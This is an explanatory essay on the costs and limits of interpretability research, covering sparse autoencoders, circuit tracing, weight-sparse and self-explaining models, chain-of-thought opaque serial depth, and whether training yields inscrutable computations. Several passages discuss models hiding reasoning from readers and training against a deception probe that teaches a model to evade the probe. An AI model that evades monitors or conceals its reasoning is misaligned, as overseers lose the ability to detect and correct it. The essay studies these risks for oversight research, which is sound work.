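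For the model with 10 billion weights described earlier, running it on 10^12 tokens takes 2 × 10^22 operations, a third of the computation used to train it. If each activation has 4,000 numbers and the autoencoder's list has 16 million features, encoding one activation takes about 1.3 × 10^11 operations, over six times as many as running the model on the token. Encoding one layer's activations for all 10^12 tokens takes 1.3 × 10^23 operations, about twice the training computation. Encoding 40 layers would take about 85 times the training computation. Storing the activations at two bytes per number would take 8 petabytes per layer, or 320 petabytes in all.

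A tenfold saving like the one from switch autoencoders would bring the 40 layers down to roughly eight times the training computation. A concept ten times rarer would cancel that saving. (The model itself faced the same scarcity. If it trained on a trillion tokens, it also saw the concept only about a thousand times. An explainer that follows training, as ARC proposes, would see those examples when the model did and wouldn't need to process the text again.)

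Someone who already has a concept in mind can avoid nearly all of this computation by collecting or writing a thousand passages about the concept, each 100 tokens long, and running the model on those. That takes 2 × 10^15 operations, ten million times fewer than running the model on a trillion tokens of ordinary text. A small probe can then learn to recognise the concept from the activations. This saving is the best argument for working on chosen questions, but it depends on someone thinking to ask them.

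### Tracing a single answer

Even with a good list of features, researchers need to find out how the model combines them. Circuit tracing does this for one prompt at a time. It uses transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but predict what one part of a layer will output, given its input. McDougall and colleagues explain that this helps because the direct effect of one transcoder feature on another is a weighted sum if the tracing program holds fixed the model's attention pattern, which determines how information moves between tokens. The program can then calculate how much each active feature contributed to later ones and to the predicted token, and drop the features that contributed little.

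The result is a graph for a person to interpret. For a prompt about the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the graph might connect a feature for Dallas to one for Texas, and then to the answer, Austin. The person has to work out what each feature means, group similar ones, and check the explanation by changing features in the original model.

When Anthropic introduced the method in 2025, its researchers needed a few hours to study a prompt of a few dozen words, and they gained a satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. If each attempt takes three hours, each success takes 12 hours, and understanding a thousand prompts would take about six years of full-time work. AI agents may reduce this time considerably. The DeepMind team reports that researchers have made some investigations systematic enough for agents to carry out.

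Finding circuits already takes less computation than it used to. Most methods intervene on the model by replacing a component's activation with its value from another input and measuring how the output changes. Faster versions use gradients to estimate many of these effects at once, but still run the model forwards and backwards for each input. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, use regression instead. They run the model once per input, record the activations, and find a small set of earlier components that predicts each later one.

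They compared the methods on 17 small transformers with known circuits. The regression took 16.3 seconds on average, while the two intervention methods took 33.7 and 49.1 seconds. Its circuits had an average of 3.2 wrong or missing connections, compared with 3.6 and 3.0 for the other two. In a separate test, they looked for autoencoder features that a model was using to guess people's professions from short biographies, so that they could remove those related to gender. Here they used a different intervention method for comparison:

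| Model | Intervention | Regression |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 258 s | 37 s |
| Gemma-2-2B | 371 s | 47 s |
| Gemma-2-9B | 908 s | 107 s |

These times don't include the time people spent deciding by hand which features concerned gender. Cutting the computation from 15 minutes to two makes little difference if someone then spends an afternoon reading features. The regression can also link features that are correlated but don't influence each other. In GPT-2, it connected a feature for hunger and thirst to one for words ending in "-self", probably because the two often occur in the same sentences. Like the intervention methods, it isn't guaranteed to find the smallest circuit, a problem that is intractable in the worst case.

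### Proofs of different lengths

Partial understanding can also have a precise mathematical value. In 2024 Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others trained a small transformer to find the largest of several numbers, and proved a lower bound on its accuracy in several ways. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* compares the proofs.

The longest proof runs the model on every possible input and gives its exact accuracy. For inputs of four numbers between 0 and 63, this would take 64^4 runs, or about 17 million. For 20 numbers, it would take about 10^36. The shortest proof states that the accuracy is at least 0 per cent, which is true of any model. The proofs in between rely on some understanding of how the network works. For example, a proof that shows that the model gives most weight to the largest number and copies it to the output doesn't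 have to check every combination. In general, the better a proof uses the network's structure, the higher the accuracy it can guarantee for a given length.

However, short proofs tended to guarantee an accuracy much lower than the model's true accuracy. A proof has to allow for the worst case in every interaction it doesn't examine, even if that interaction hardly affects the result. ARC concluded that guarantees of this kind are unworkable for large networks. It wrote its own explanation of the same model, which estimates these small effects instead of assuming the worst case. The resulting accuracy estimates were much closer to the true accuracy, but they aren't guaranteed.

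ARC also has a way to measure how much an explanation achieves, called surprise accounting. It adds the bits needed to specify the explanation to the bits of surprise that remain. One of ARC's examples is a circuit with eight inputs that outputs 1 in all 256 possible cases. Without an explanation, the surprise is 256 bits. Specifying that the last gate is an OR, which outputs 1 three-quarters of the time on random inputs, takes one bit and reduces the total to about 107. Supporters of partial accounts have in mind explanations like this, which are short but remove much of the surprise.

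The rest of the example is less favourable to this view. Describing the pattern of NOT gates takes another 15 bits and lowers the total by less than a tenth of a bit. Describing the pattern of AND and OR gates then takes 7 more and removes all the remaining surprise, bringing the total to 23. Together, the two patterns show that the two halves of the circuit always give opposite outputs, so one of them must be 1. Someone who stopped as soon as the gains shrank would have missed the complete explanation.

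### The case for a full account

Supporters of complete reverse-engineering replied to the DeepMind team within days. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), a personal opinion piece by an OpenAI researcher, compares targeted experiments to finding a bug by adding print statements to a program. Each print statement provides a little information, and the overall picture may be misleading, whereas a proper debugger can quickly reveal that several assumptions were wrong. The researcher also expects future AI to be very different from today's models, so people who know why a safety method works are more likely to foresee when it will stop working.

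Others objected to how the DeepMind team chooses its research. One commenter doubted that Newton or Darwin could have predicted how their work would change the world, and thought that demanding results within ten years would discourage such discoveries. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* points out that biologists haven't given up on understanding living things, and that neural networks should be easier to understand because people designed and built them.

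AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* doubts that anyone can explain a terabyte-sized model briefly enough for people to grasp. One person reading full-time at 250 words a minute would need more than 5,000 years to read a terabyte of plain text. A commenter on the OpenAI researcher's post argued that even answering a single question with certainty requires knowledge of the whole network, because some hidden structure elsewhere in it could invalidate the answer. The commenter saw little difference between accepting approximate answers and the pragmatic approach.

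This seems right for anyone who wants certainty, but it doesn't settle how much a partial account could miss. With Sonnet 4.5, a sudden drop to 0 per cent made people suspicious, and they knew what to look for. A model that hid its reasoning well might give no such warning. Another commenter worried that developers who train models to do well on a partial measure will encourage them to hide whatever the measure detects. A deeper understanding might be harder to evade, but nobody has tested this on a large model with anything close to a full account.

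The two groups disagree less than their titles suggest. The DeepMind team can't rule out that complete reverse-engineering will work, and wants the field to keep pursuing it alongside other approaches. The OpenAI researcher concedes that it may be impossible, and that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests of understanding. A year later, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still lists the pragmatic and ambitious approaches as separate directions for the field.

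The OpenAI researcher's main evidence of progress is that circuits have become much simpler. In 2022, researchers needed more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, to explain how a small model completes sentences with the right name. OpenAI can now explain behaviour of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, often in a day's work. But it trained new models that were easier to interpret, and has not yet shown that the method works on existing ones.

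## The view that models should be trained to be readable from the start

OpenAI's easier-to-interpret models are an example of a different approach, whose supporters would rather spend computation on making knowledge explicit during training than on extracting it afterwards. Ordinary training rewards a network only for accurate outputs, so when many programs do equally well, it doesn't favour one that people can follow. A developer can change that by restricting the network's connections or by requiring it to give a reason with each answer.

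Training models to be readable from the start might also remove some doubts about extraction. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) point out that ordinary training doesn't tie any explanation to the computation behind the output. If a model has to compute its answer from quantities with known meanings, nobody needs to guess afterwards which ones it used.

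### Weight-sparse transformers

In an ordinary, or dense, transformer, nearly every weight is nonzero, so a neuron can take input from every channel that feeds its layer. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code with most of the weights set to zero. They started with a dense network and, after each step of gradient descent, kept only the largest entries in each weight matrix. They gradually lowered the number kept, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. With so few connections, a network can't easily spread one concept over many neurons.

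To measure the effect, they wrote 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a piece of quoted text should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task they searched for the smallest set of components, called a circuit, that could still do the task when all the others were frozen at their average values. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of dense models that predicted code equally well. Disabling only the circuit badly damaged the model's performance on the task.

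The circuit for quotation marks has 12 components and 9 connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where that signal determines the closing mark.

Another circuit detects whether a list is nested inside another by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and cause mistakes. It did, and it also caused mistakes in dense models of similar ability.

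Weight-sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. Better engineering could reduce this, but part of the gap comes from hardware. An H100 graphics chip does about 989 trillion operations a second when it multiplies dense blocks of numbers, and about 60 trillion for anything else. The nonzero weights in a sparse model are too scattered to form dense blocks. Gao and colleagues conclude that sparse models can't match the hardware efficiency of dense ones, and that training a frontier model this way is infeasible. In the post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, one of the researchers calls the need to train a new model "a downside of our approach", which they accept because it makes the circuits so clean.

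### Later tests

Barez and colleagues reported in November 2026 that it remains difficult to keep these models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) uses models with about 416 million total weights, but they have the same depth and width as most of OpenAI's. They are also much less sparse, since at least one weight in ten stays nonzero.

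A milder method works on larger models. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) trained finished models further to remove as many attention connections between tokens as possible while keeping the prediction error close to a set limit. OLMo-7B, which has 7 billion weights, ended up using 0.44 per cent of its attention connections, and its error rose only from 2.25 to about 2.29. Across the models they tested, circuits had up to 100 times fewer connections between components. The method does not require training a new model, but it leaves the neurons between the attention steps as dense as before.

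Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested whether people could understand single weights. They removed one weight at a time and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule describing those places, which they tested on new text. They found reliable rules for about 15 per cent of the nonzero weights they sampled in OpenAI's sparse model and 10 per cent in another sparse model, compared with 1.5 and 0.4 per cent in two dense models. Sparsity helps a great deal, but most nonzero weights in the sparse models still lack such a rule.

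The small circuits can also be misleading. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a replication from the Anthropic Fellows Program, confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits. But the same search found a circuit for a nonsense task, in which the model had to follow a male name with "is" and a female name with "when". That circuit had about 30 components, compared with about 10 for choosing the right pronoun.

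In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. The search for circuits used only sentences in which the names had opposite genders. When both names had the same gender, the full model was still right 81 per cent of the time, but many of the extracted circuits were almost always wrong. They evidently solved the original examples in a different way from the full model. According to the replication, the search method was at fault, which means extraction can go wrong even in a model built to be readable. The replication does not settle whether weight-sparse training is worthwhile.

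### Networks that give a reason with each answer

In *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) train a network to output a sufficient reason with each answer, without trying to make its internals readable. During training, the network processes each example twice. The first pass produces an answer and a score for each pixel or word, and the inputs that score at least one half form the reason. The second pass keeps those inputs and changes the others. Training penalizes the network if its answer changes, and adds a penalty that grows with the size of the reason. The network learns to produce a short reason, but not necessarily the smallest one, which is intractable to find in general.

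The table compares this with three methods that search for a reason after ordinary training, using photographs from the ImageNet collection.

| Method | Time per reason | Share of the image in the reason | Reasons that survived an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to give reasons | about 0.0001 s | 0.46% | 80.9% |
| Anchors | 119 s | 20.3% | 88.9% |
| SIS | 262 s | 0.15% | 77.3% |
| Gradient search | 267 s | 79.0% | 90.9% |

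The attack searches for small changes to the remaining pixels that would alter the answer. A reason that survives it could still fail under a change the attack didn't find. The trained network was also 4.7 per cent less accurate on ImageNet than an ordinary one. Accuracy fell by about 2 per cent on a collection of smaller images and by less than 1 per cent on two language tasks, but rose slightly on handwritten digits.

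Training on ImageNet took about 287,000 seconds instead of 74,000. Anchors, the fastest of the other methods, could produce about 1,800 explanations in the extra time. If the timings are comparable, anyone who wants a reason for every answer will soon make up the extra training time. But the reason identifies only the pixels that were enough for the answer, not what the network worked out from them.

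### A language model with named concepts

Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs built a language model called Steerling-8B around concepts that people can name. They first developed software that labelled more than a trillion tokens of text with over 33,000 concepts. A module between the model's last layer and its output rewrites each activation as the sum of three parts: named concepts, a larger set of unnamed concepts that the model learns for itself, and a remainder. The score for each possible next word is a weighted sum of these parts, so the program can calculate exactly how much each concept contributed.

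The module accounts for about 4 per cent of the model's 8 billion weights. With the same list of concepts, it would make up 89 per cent of a model with 10 million weights, but less than 1 per cent of the largest models. Pretraining took 320 graphics chips about 21 days, or 161,000 chip-hours. Steerling-8B came within about 10 per cent of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation.

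This takes far less computation than weight sparsity, but it makes much less of the model explicit. The concepts account for about 88 per cent of the output scores, but that figure includes unnamed concepts, which someone still has to interpret. Madsen and colleagues could have raised the figure to 100 per cent by removing the remainder, but they kept it because the model did noticeably worse without it. The layers before the module are ordinary transformer layers, so a user can see which concepts led to a word but not how the model arrived at those concepts.

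### Written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This reasoning is already explicit, so it doesn't have to be extracted. Models produce it anyway because it helps with hard problems.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, explain why some of a model's working has to appear in its text. A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, and the last layer's result can return to the first only as a written token. A calculation that needs more successive steps than one pass allows must therefore go through the text.

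Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of successive operations between two readable points. Operations that can happen at the same time count as one step. For example, adding four numbers takes two steps, because a computer can add two pairs at once and then add the results. Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, has a calculated depth of at most 11,662. A chain of thought with 1,000 tokens could therefore involve up to 11.7 million successive steps, but at most 11,662 of them would occur between one readable token and the next.

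These limits apply to what a model can do without writing it down, and they don't measure how much of its reasoning it writes down. A model can do a lot in 11,662 steps, especially since each step can include many operations in parallel. A token also conveys little information, at most 18 bits if the vocabulary has about 260,000 entries, while the activations behind it contain thousands of numbers. The written reasoning may also be plausible without being the real basis of the answer.

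Changing a model's design could hide much more of its computation. In a recurrent network, which passes activations directly from one token to the next, the opaque depth grows with the length of the text. Some researchers have proposed feeding the last layer's activations back into the model in place of a written token. If nobody could read those activations, all 11.7 million steps in the example could be hidden. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) develops a related measure to track such changes. The measure counts a point as readable only if it is rooted in natural language.

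Both measures describe what a design permits, so they can't show whether models write down a smaller share of their reasoning than before. Training might reduce that share even if the design stays the same. Models first learn to write by imitating human text, but reinforcement learning then rewards them for reasoning that leads to correct answers, whether or not people can follow it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think that imitation still has more influence, but that this could change if developers greatly expand reinforcement learning.

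### When readability costs less than extraction

Let R be the total running cost of an ordinary model over its lifetime, and E the one-off cost of extracting what it knows. If an equally capable readable model costs k times as much to run, it adds (k − 1)R. Readability is therefore cheaper when

(k − 1)R < E.

Nobody knows E for a full account of a large model. As an illustration, suppose it equals the computation used in training, as ARC hopes. E is then 6 × 10^22 operations for the earlier model with 10 billion weights. Processing one token with that model takes 2 × 10^10 operations. The table gives the amount of use at which the two approaches require equal computation.

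| k | Tokens processed at break-even | Time to reach it at a billion tokens a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 75 trillion | 205 years |
| 2 | 3 trillion | 8 years |
| 100 | 30 billion | 1 month |
| 1,000 | 3 billion | 3 days |

Heavy use favours extraction because it is done once, while the readable model needs more compute every time it runs. The more compute extraction takes, the later the break-even point. If E were 85 times the training compute, as in the earlier estimate for finding rare concepts with sparse autoencoders, a readable model with k = 100 would use less compute in total for about seven years. A developer who replaces the model every few months would also have to repeat the extraction each time.

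However, the formula understates the compute that weight-sparse models need, because it leaves out training. Let T be the compute used to train the ordinary model. If the readable model also takes k times as much compute to train, the condition becomes (k − 1)(R + T) < E. With k = 100, the extra training alone takes 99T, so extraction would use less compute even if nobody ever ran the model, unless E exceeded 99T.

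The result is different when extraction has to be repeated for every answer. The networks that Bassan and colleagues trained need more compute to train but hardly more to run, while the methods used for comparison take minutes per image. With heavy use, the readable model therefore needs less compute overall. Steerling-8B's 4 per cent corresponds roughly to the first row of the table, if the compute needed to run a model is proportional to its number of weights. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because Steerling-8B's concepts fall well short of the full account that E is supposed to produce.

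### Small readable models as references

A company will probably lose its customers if its model costs 100 times as much to run as a rival's equally capable model, so competition should eliminate any form of readability this expensive. Competition is less likely to eliminate forms with an overhead of 4 per cent, or written reasoning while it helps models solve problems.

Supporters of weight sparsity can reply that researchers could train a small readable model as a reference for large dense models, without having to sell it. Training a dense model with 100 million weights on 2 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^18 operations. Even if a sparse equivalent took 1,000 times as many, it would need only 2 per cent of the computation used to train the model with 10 billion weights.

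Gao and colleagues would like to build a series of such models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model from 2020, which would take a lot of computation. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and trained on about 300 billion tokens, which takes roughly 3 × 10^23 operations. A model of this kind at the same level would take 100 to 1,000 times as many, or between 3 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^26, though current training methods would need less.

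A model trained to be readable can be used to test extraction tools. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small model on children's stories, with only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer's feed-forward part active at a time. Most of the model's neurons have a recognisable meaning, so they can serve as an answer key. When the researchers applied a sparse autoencoder and a transcoder to one layer, the transcoder's features matched the true neurons much better, with an average similarity of 0.71, compared with 0.47 for the autoencoder (1 would be a perfect match). With an ordinary model, they would have had no answer key to show which tool was more accurate.

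A readable model can also be connected directly to a dense one. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with "bridges", small networks that translate between its activations and those of an existing dense model. They changed the sparse model's channel that distinguishes single from double quotation marks, then translated the change into the dense model's activations. This made the dense model much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A test on another task had a weaker effect in the expected direction.

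These were small models and simple tasks. A small model is useful as a reference only if the large model solves the problem in a similar way, and the comparison of GPT-2 with DistilGPT-2 showed that even a model trained to copy another can lose or move the original's circuits. Small models also can't be used to explain abilities they don't have. Gao and colleagues suggest bridging a sparse model to a frontier model on only a narrow range of text, such as cases involving deception or refusal. That would take less computation, but someone would again have to know in advance which behaviour to examine.

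## Does ordinary training produce computations that resist explanation?

Training a model to be readable is worth large sacrifices only if people can't find out what ordinary models know in some other way. If the assumptions behind obfuscation hold, some programs contain information that no efficient method can extract. But cryptographers build those programs on purpose, and nobody knows whether gradient descent ever produces one. Optimists and pessimists about extracting knowledge from models disagree mainly about whether it does.

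### What gradient descent can't learn

One reason for optimism is that training can't find the most inscrutable functions. A pseudorandom function, for example, has a secret key of, say, 128 bits. Anyone with the key can compute the function quickly, but by definition there is no fast way to tell its outputs from coin flips without the key. If a network trained on a billion labelled examples of the function could predict new labels better than chance, it would provide such a way. So the training must fail, whatever the network's design.

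The argument shows that training won't learn a pseudorandom function from examples. But training might still find a program for an easy function that is too tangled to understand, since even a program that checks whether a number is divisible by 6 can be obfuscated.

*Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2020) studies how gradient descent searches for parities. Each of n variables is +1 or −1, and the label is the product of an unknown subset of them. Two different parities agree on exactly half of all possible inputs, so computing the wrong parity gives no information about the right one. Gradient descent works by measuring how well the network, and slightly altered versions of it, correlate with the target. If none of them do, gradient descent has no information about how to improve the network.

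Abbe and Sandon define the cross-predictability CP of a class of functions as the average squared correlation between two functions drawn from it at random. For random parities of 100 inputs, CP is 2^(−100). If gradient descent uses m examples per step and its gradients contain noise of size σ, the chance of error on a new input is at least

1/2 − (J/σ)(1/m + CP)^(1/4).

J is the total length of the steps the network would take if its labels were random. If J/σ is 10,000 and each step uses the whole distribution, the network can be right at most 50.03 per cent of the time. If each step instead uses a million examples, the formula gives no useful limit.

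The formula has to fail for small batches, because Abbe and Sandon also prove that gradient descent with one example per step and specially constructed starting weights can learn whatever any efficient algorithm can learn, including parities. The starting weights make the network imitate that algorithm as it trains. In *On the Complexity of Learning Neural Networks*, Song, Vempala and colleagues (2017) described small networks that are exponentially hard to learn for any algorithm that uses only approximate averages over the data. They counted every known version of stochastic gradient descent among these algorithms, but Abbe and Sandon's result shows that gradient descent with one example per step can learn more than these algorithms can.

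Ordinary training starts from random weights, which restricts what it can learn. *On the non-universality of deep learning* (2022) considers a function that adds up inputs, each +1 or −1, and returns the remainder on division by 8. Fully connected networks with Gaussian starting weights can't learn this function by stochastic gradient descent if a standard cryptographic problem, learning parities with noise, is hard. The random start favours neither sign of any input, so a network that could learn the function could also learn it with an unknown set of input signs flipped, and that would solve the cryptographic problem. A person can write the function in one line, so how hard a function is to learn by gradient descent is evidently a poor guide to how hard it is for people to read.

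### Watching the structure form

The better argument for optimism is that networks can acquire structure one piece at a time. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) studies a small network that learns modular addition, in which sums wrap around like hours on a clock. In one experiment, the encoding of the numbers combined three waves with strengths of 10, 5 and 2.5. The network learned the waves one at a time, strongest first. Someone watching the training would have seen three separate additions, each of which improved the network's answers.

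In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, ARC accepts that analyzing a model's finished weights would be hopeless in the worst case if someone had obfuscated them. ARC's workaround is to watch training and record new structure as it forms. It gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that learned board games without any outside data. The rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed determine all its weights. Together they form a short description of the weights, but one that is very slow to use because the reader has to repeat the training. ARC speculates that a good explanation might be a series of programs, each longer than the last but faster to run.

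In an extreme case, an efficient algorithm could learn a simple rule and then obfuscate its own program. Abbe and Sandon's theorem suggests that gradient descent could imitate such an algorithm from the right starting weights. Even then, anyone with those weights and the training data could replay the training and see the rule before it was obfuscated.

Ordinary training starts with random weights rather than a readable original that is then scrambled, and every later version of the network may be as unreadable as the last. Watching training therefore helps only if each small change is easier to explain than the accumulated result, and ARC has no general method for explaining the changes. ARC also mentions a difficult case, in which a network starts by computing a one-way function of its own weights. A compact description of the weights might then be much less useful than one of the function's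 output.

Most studies of models during training have been small. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) calls scale arguably the biggest barrier, because the most detailed analyses cover models with only a few layers.

Christiano's confidence that good explanations exist rests on his argument in *Returning to ARC* that neural networks are more complex than the other computations people study, but not different in kind. He admits that nobody can yet explain a language model well enough to predict its behaviour. If he gives GPT-5.6 random problems from a simple family, he can find out how many it will solve only by running it.

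### How training could hide structure

Gradient descent might produce unreadable computations just by learning many overlapping methods, without discovering cryptography. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) found that networks trained on modular addition don't all learn the same algorithm. Some use a method called the clock, some use one called the pizza, and others use more complicated procedures. A single network can also run several algorithms in parallel. If that happens with a task this simple, a large language model could have many overlapping methods for one skill, and an engineer who switched off one of them might see no change in the model's output.

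An explanation of an easy case may also fail to cover a harder one. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested this on a Llama model with 8 billion weights, using entity binding, the task of tracking which things in a text belong together. A circuit extracted from the simplest version failed to reproduce the model's behaviour on larger versions.

Some learned computations may have no short description. Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, published a small transformer trained on a secret labelling rule and challenged people to recover the rule. *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2 (EIS VII #2)* recounts that Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn, who had solved Casper's earlier challenge, didn't find pseudocode for the rule but made a strong case that finding any would be intractable. Casper marked the challenge as solved,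 with an asterisk.

Developers could also create pressure to hide structure. Suppose they penalise a model during training whenever a probe detects deception. Gradient descent can reduce the penalty by making the model less deceptive or by changing its activations so that the probe no longer works, and the penalty doesn't favour the first. An explainer that followed training would have a record of these changes. But ARC wants to eventually train models against the explainer's own estimates, so the explainer would come under the same pressure as the probe.

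### Networks that do modular addition

Researchers have explained networks for modular addition more thoroughly than almost any others. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained a network with 512 neurons to add two numbers from 0 to 22 and give the remainder on division by 23. After training, its 23,552 weights form simple waves. Each neuron gives the number j an input weight of α cos(ωj + φ) and the answer j an output weight of β cos(ωj + 2φ), where ω is 2πk/23 and k is one of 11 possible frequencies.

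To see how this adds x and y, suppose that each neuron squares its input, as He and colleagues assume in their theory. The square of cos(ωx + φ) + cos(ωy + φ) contains the term cos(ω(x + y) + 2φ). Multiply this by the output wave and average over neurons whose phases φ are evenly spread, and what remains is

½ cos(ω(x + y − j)),

which is largest when j is the correct answer. The rest of the square leaves weaker waves with peaks at 2x and 2y. If all 11 frequencies contribute equally, the correct answer gets a score of 5.25, 2x and 2y get 2.375 each, and every other number gets −0.5. For 3 + 5, the network would prefer 8 but also give some support to 6 and 10.

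He and colleagues also explain where the waves come from. Each neuron starts as a random mixture of frequencies. The frequency that starts strongest and has the best-aligned phases grows fastest and crowds out the others.

This network took far less work to train than to explain. By the earlier rule of thumb, 100,000 passes over all 529 pairs of numbers take about 7.5 × 10^12 operations, or about two hours at a billion operations a second. The explanation took about four years, and He and colleagues cite more than a dozen earlier papers on the problem. Researchers do not need to repeat most of that work. Anyone who knows about the waves can use the Fourier transform, a standard calculation, to find each neuron's frequency, and *The Clock and the Pizza* describes tests that automatically identify which algorithm a network uses.

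Longer training made these networks easier to explain. When He and colleagues trained on only some of the pairs, the network first memorised them and only much later gave correct answers for the rest. During this later period, weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero, removed leftover noise from the waves.

### AlgZoo

The networks in ARC's *AlgZoo* have between 8 and 1,408 weights. ARC has spent the most time on the ones that take in a list of numbers one at a time and output the position of the second-largest.

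| Weights | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | Explained? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | Yes |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less, in ARC's view |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Only in part |

An explanation here must derive an estimate of the network's accuracy from its weights. The smallest network divides all pairs of numbers into six regions and applies a different linear formula in each. ARC checked the regions one by one and deduced an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, which would have taken tens of thousands of samples to measure. By surprise accounting, the checks total about 40 bits. ARC considers an explanation full if this total is no more than the number of bits of selection used to find the weights, and thinks 40 plausibly meets this standard.

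Checking every region soon becomes impossible, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the computation. For the 32-weight network, ARC reduced the work by using approximate symmetries. For the 432-weight network, it looked for features instead, and found that five of the 16 neurons track running maxima, such as the largest number so far. ARC used this idea to build a 22-neuron network by hand that is 99 per cent accurate. But most of the other 11 neurons in the trained network are densely connected, and ARC couldn't match most of the trained neurons to the ones it had built. As a result, it has no good way to deduce the trained network's accuracy of 95.3 per cent.

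Readers of ARC's post have since made some progress. One found that removing almost any part of the network greatly reduces its accuracy, and described how the activations follow a spiral as the network reads the list. ARC replied by asking for an estimate of accuracy based on patterns deduced from the weights instead of observed while the network runs.

Researchers can explain a network with 23,552 weights but not one with 432, partly because ARC's standard is stricter. The networks also differ. All 512 neurons in the addition network do the same thing with different frequencies and phases, so one description covers them all. The dense neurons in the smaller network don't seem to share a pattern. Irregularity may be a bigger obstacle to explanation than size, which would make language models hard to explain if much of what they learn is irregular.

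ARC's failure doesn't show that the 432-weight network has no explanation. The contestant jamesrahenry said that even for the deep untrained networks in Phase 1 of ARC's contest, the best approach was still to run the network on random inputs and average the results. Some of the difficulty therefore comes from the methods rather than from training.

### Does size make explanation harder?

Sparse autoencoders need more features for larger language models, but other tests give less consistent results. In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) compared three Pythia models with three Qwen2.5 models by switching off attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, starting with the most important. The table shows how many heads Venkatesh had to switch off to cause 80 per cent of the possible damage on three tasks: choosing the right name in a sentence, continuing a repeated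 sequence and recalling facts that every model in the family knew.

| Model | Names | Sequences | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | more than 20 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

Model family mattered far more than model size. Venkatesh attributes this to grouped query attention, a design in which several attention heads share some of their weights to save memory. Most leading models use this design or a similar one, so they might be easier to study than people assume.

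This conclusion calls for caution. Removing one shared component in a Qwen model disables six or seven heads at once, so the counts for the two families aren't directly comparable. The models also differ in their training data. Venkatesh's text gives eight removals for facts in the smallest Qwen model, but the table gives one. The most important component in the larger Qwen models was often in the first layer. Removing it may simply stop the model from processing the sentence properly, which would reveal little about how the model finds the answer. Even within the Pythia family, the trend depended on the choice of facts. When Venkatesh tested each model on all the facts it knew, the counts fell as the models got larger, from 135 to 36 to 4.

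A large model may also use the same method as a small one. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) test this without knowing what the method is. They alter parts of each model that don't affect the task, then check whether the two models' activations differ more from each other than from those of their own altered versions. A score of 1 means the models are indistinguishable by this test. On the task of choosing the right name, pairs of models within the Pythia and GPT-2 families averaged 0.73 and 0.92, while pairs from different families averaged 0.13. Pythia-160M and Pythia-2.8B appear to share a method, so an explanation of the smaller model could also apply to the larger one, which is about 18 times its size. However, Sun and Toneva cite earlier research showing that the larger models use more components to carry out the same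 method.

*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) compared eleven image models on three datasets with five explanation methods, and found that larger models did not consistently get better explanations. Madsen and colleagues, who built their models to be readable, found that measures of readability improved as they increased training computation a thousandfold.

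These studies count components or score partial explanations, but none measures how the computation needed for a full explanation changes as models grow. A model with few important attention heads may still perform very complicated computations inside them.

### What would settle the matter

The most informative result would be an explainer whose computation grows no faster than that of training across several network sizes. Researchers could train similar networks with 400, 4,000, 40,000 and 400,000 weights and compare the computation needed to explain each network with the computation needed to train it. If the ratio stayed constant, ARC's view would look much more plausible. If the ratio grew with the square root of the number of weights, it would be about 4,800 times higher for a model with 10 billion weights than for the 432-weight network.

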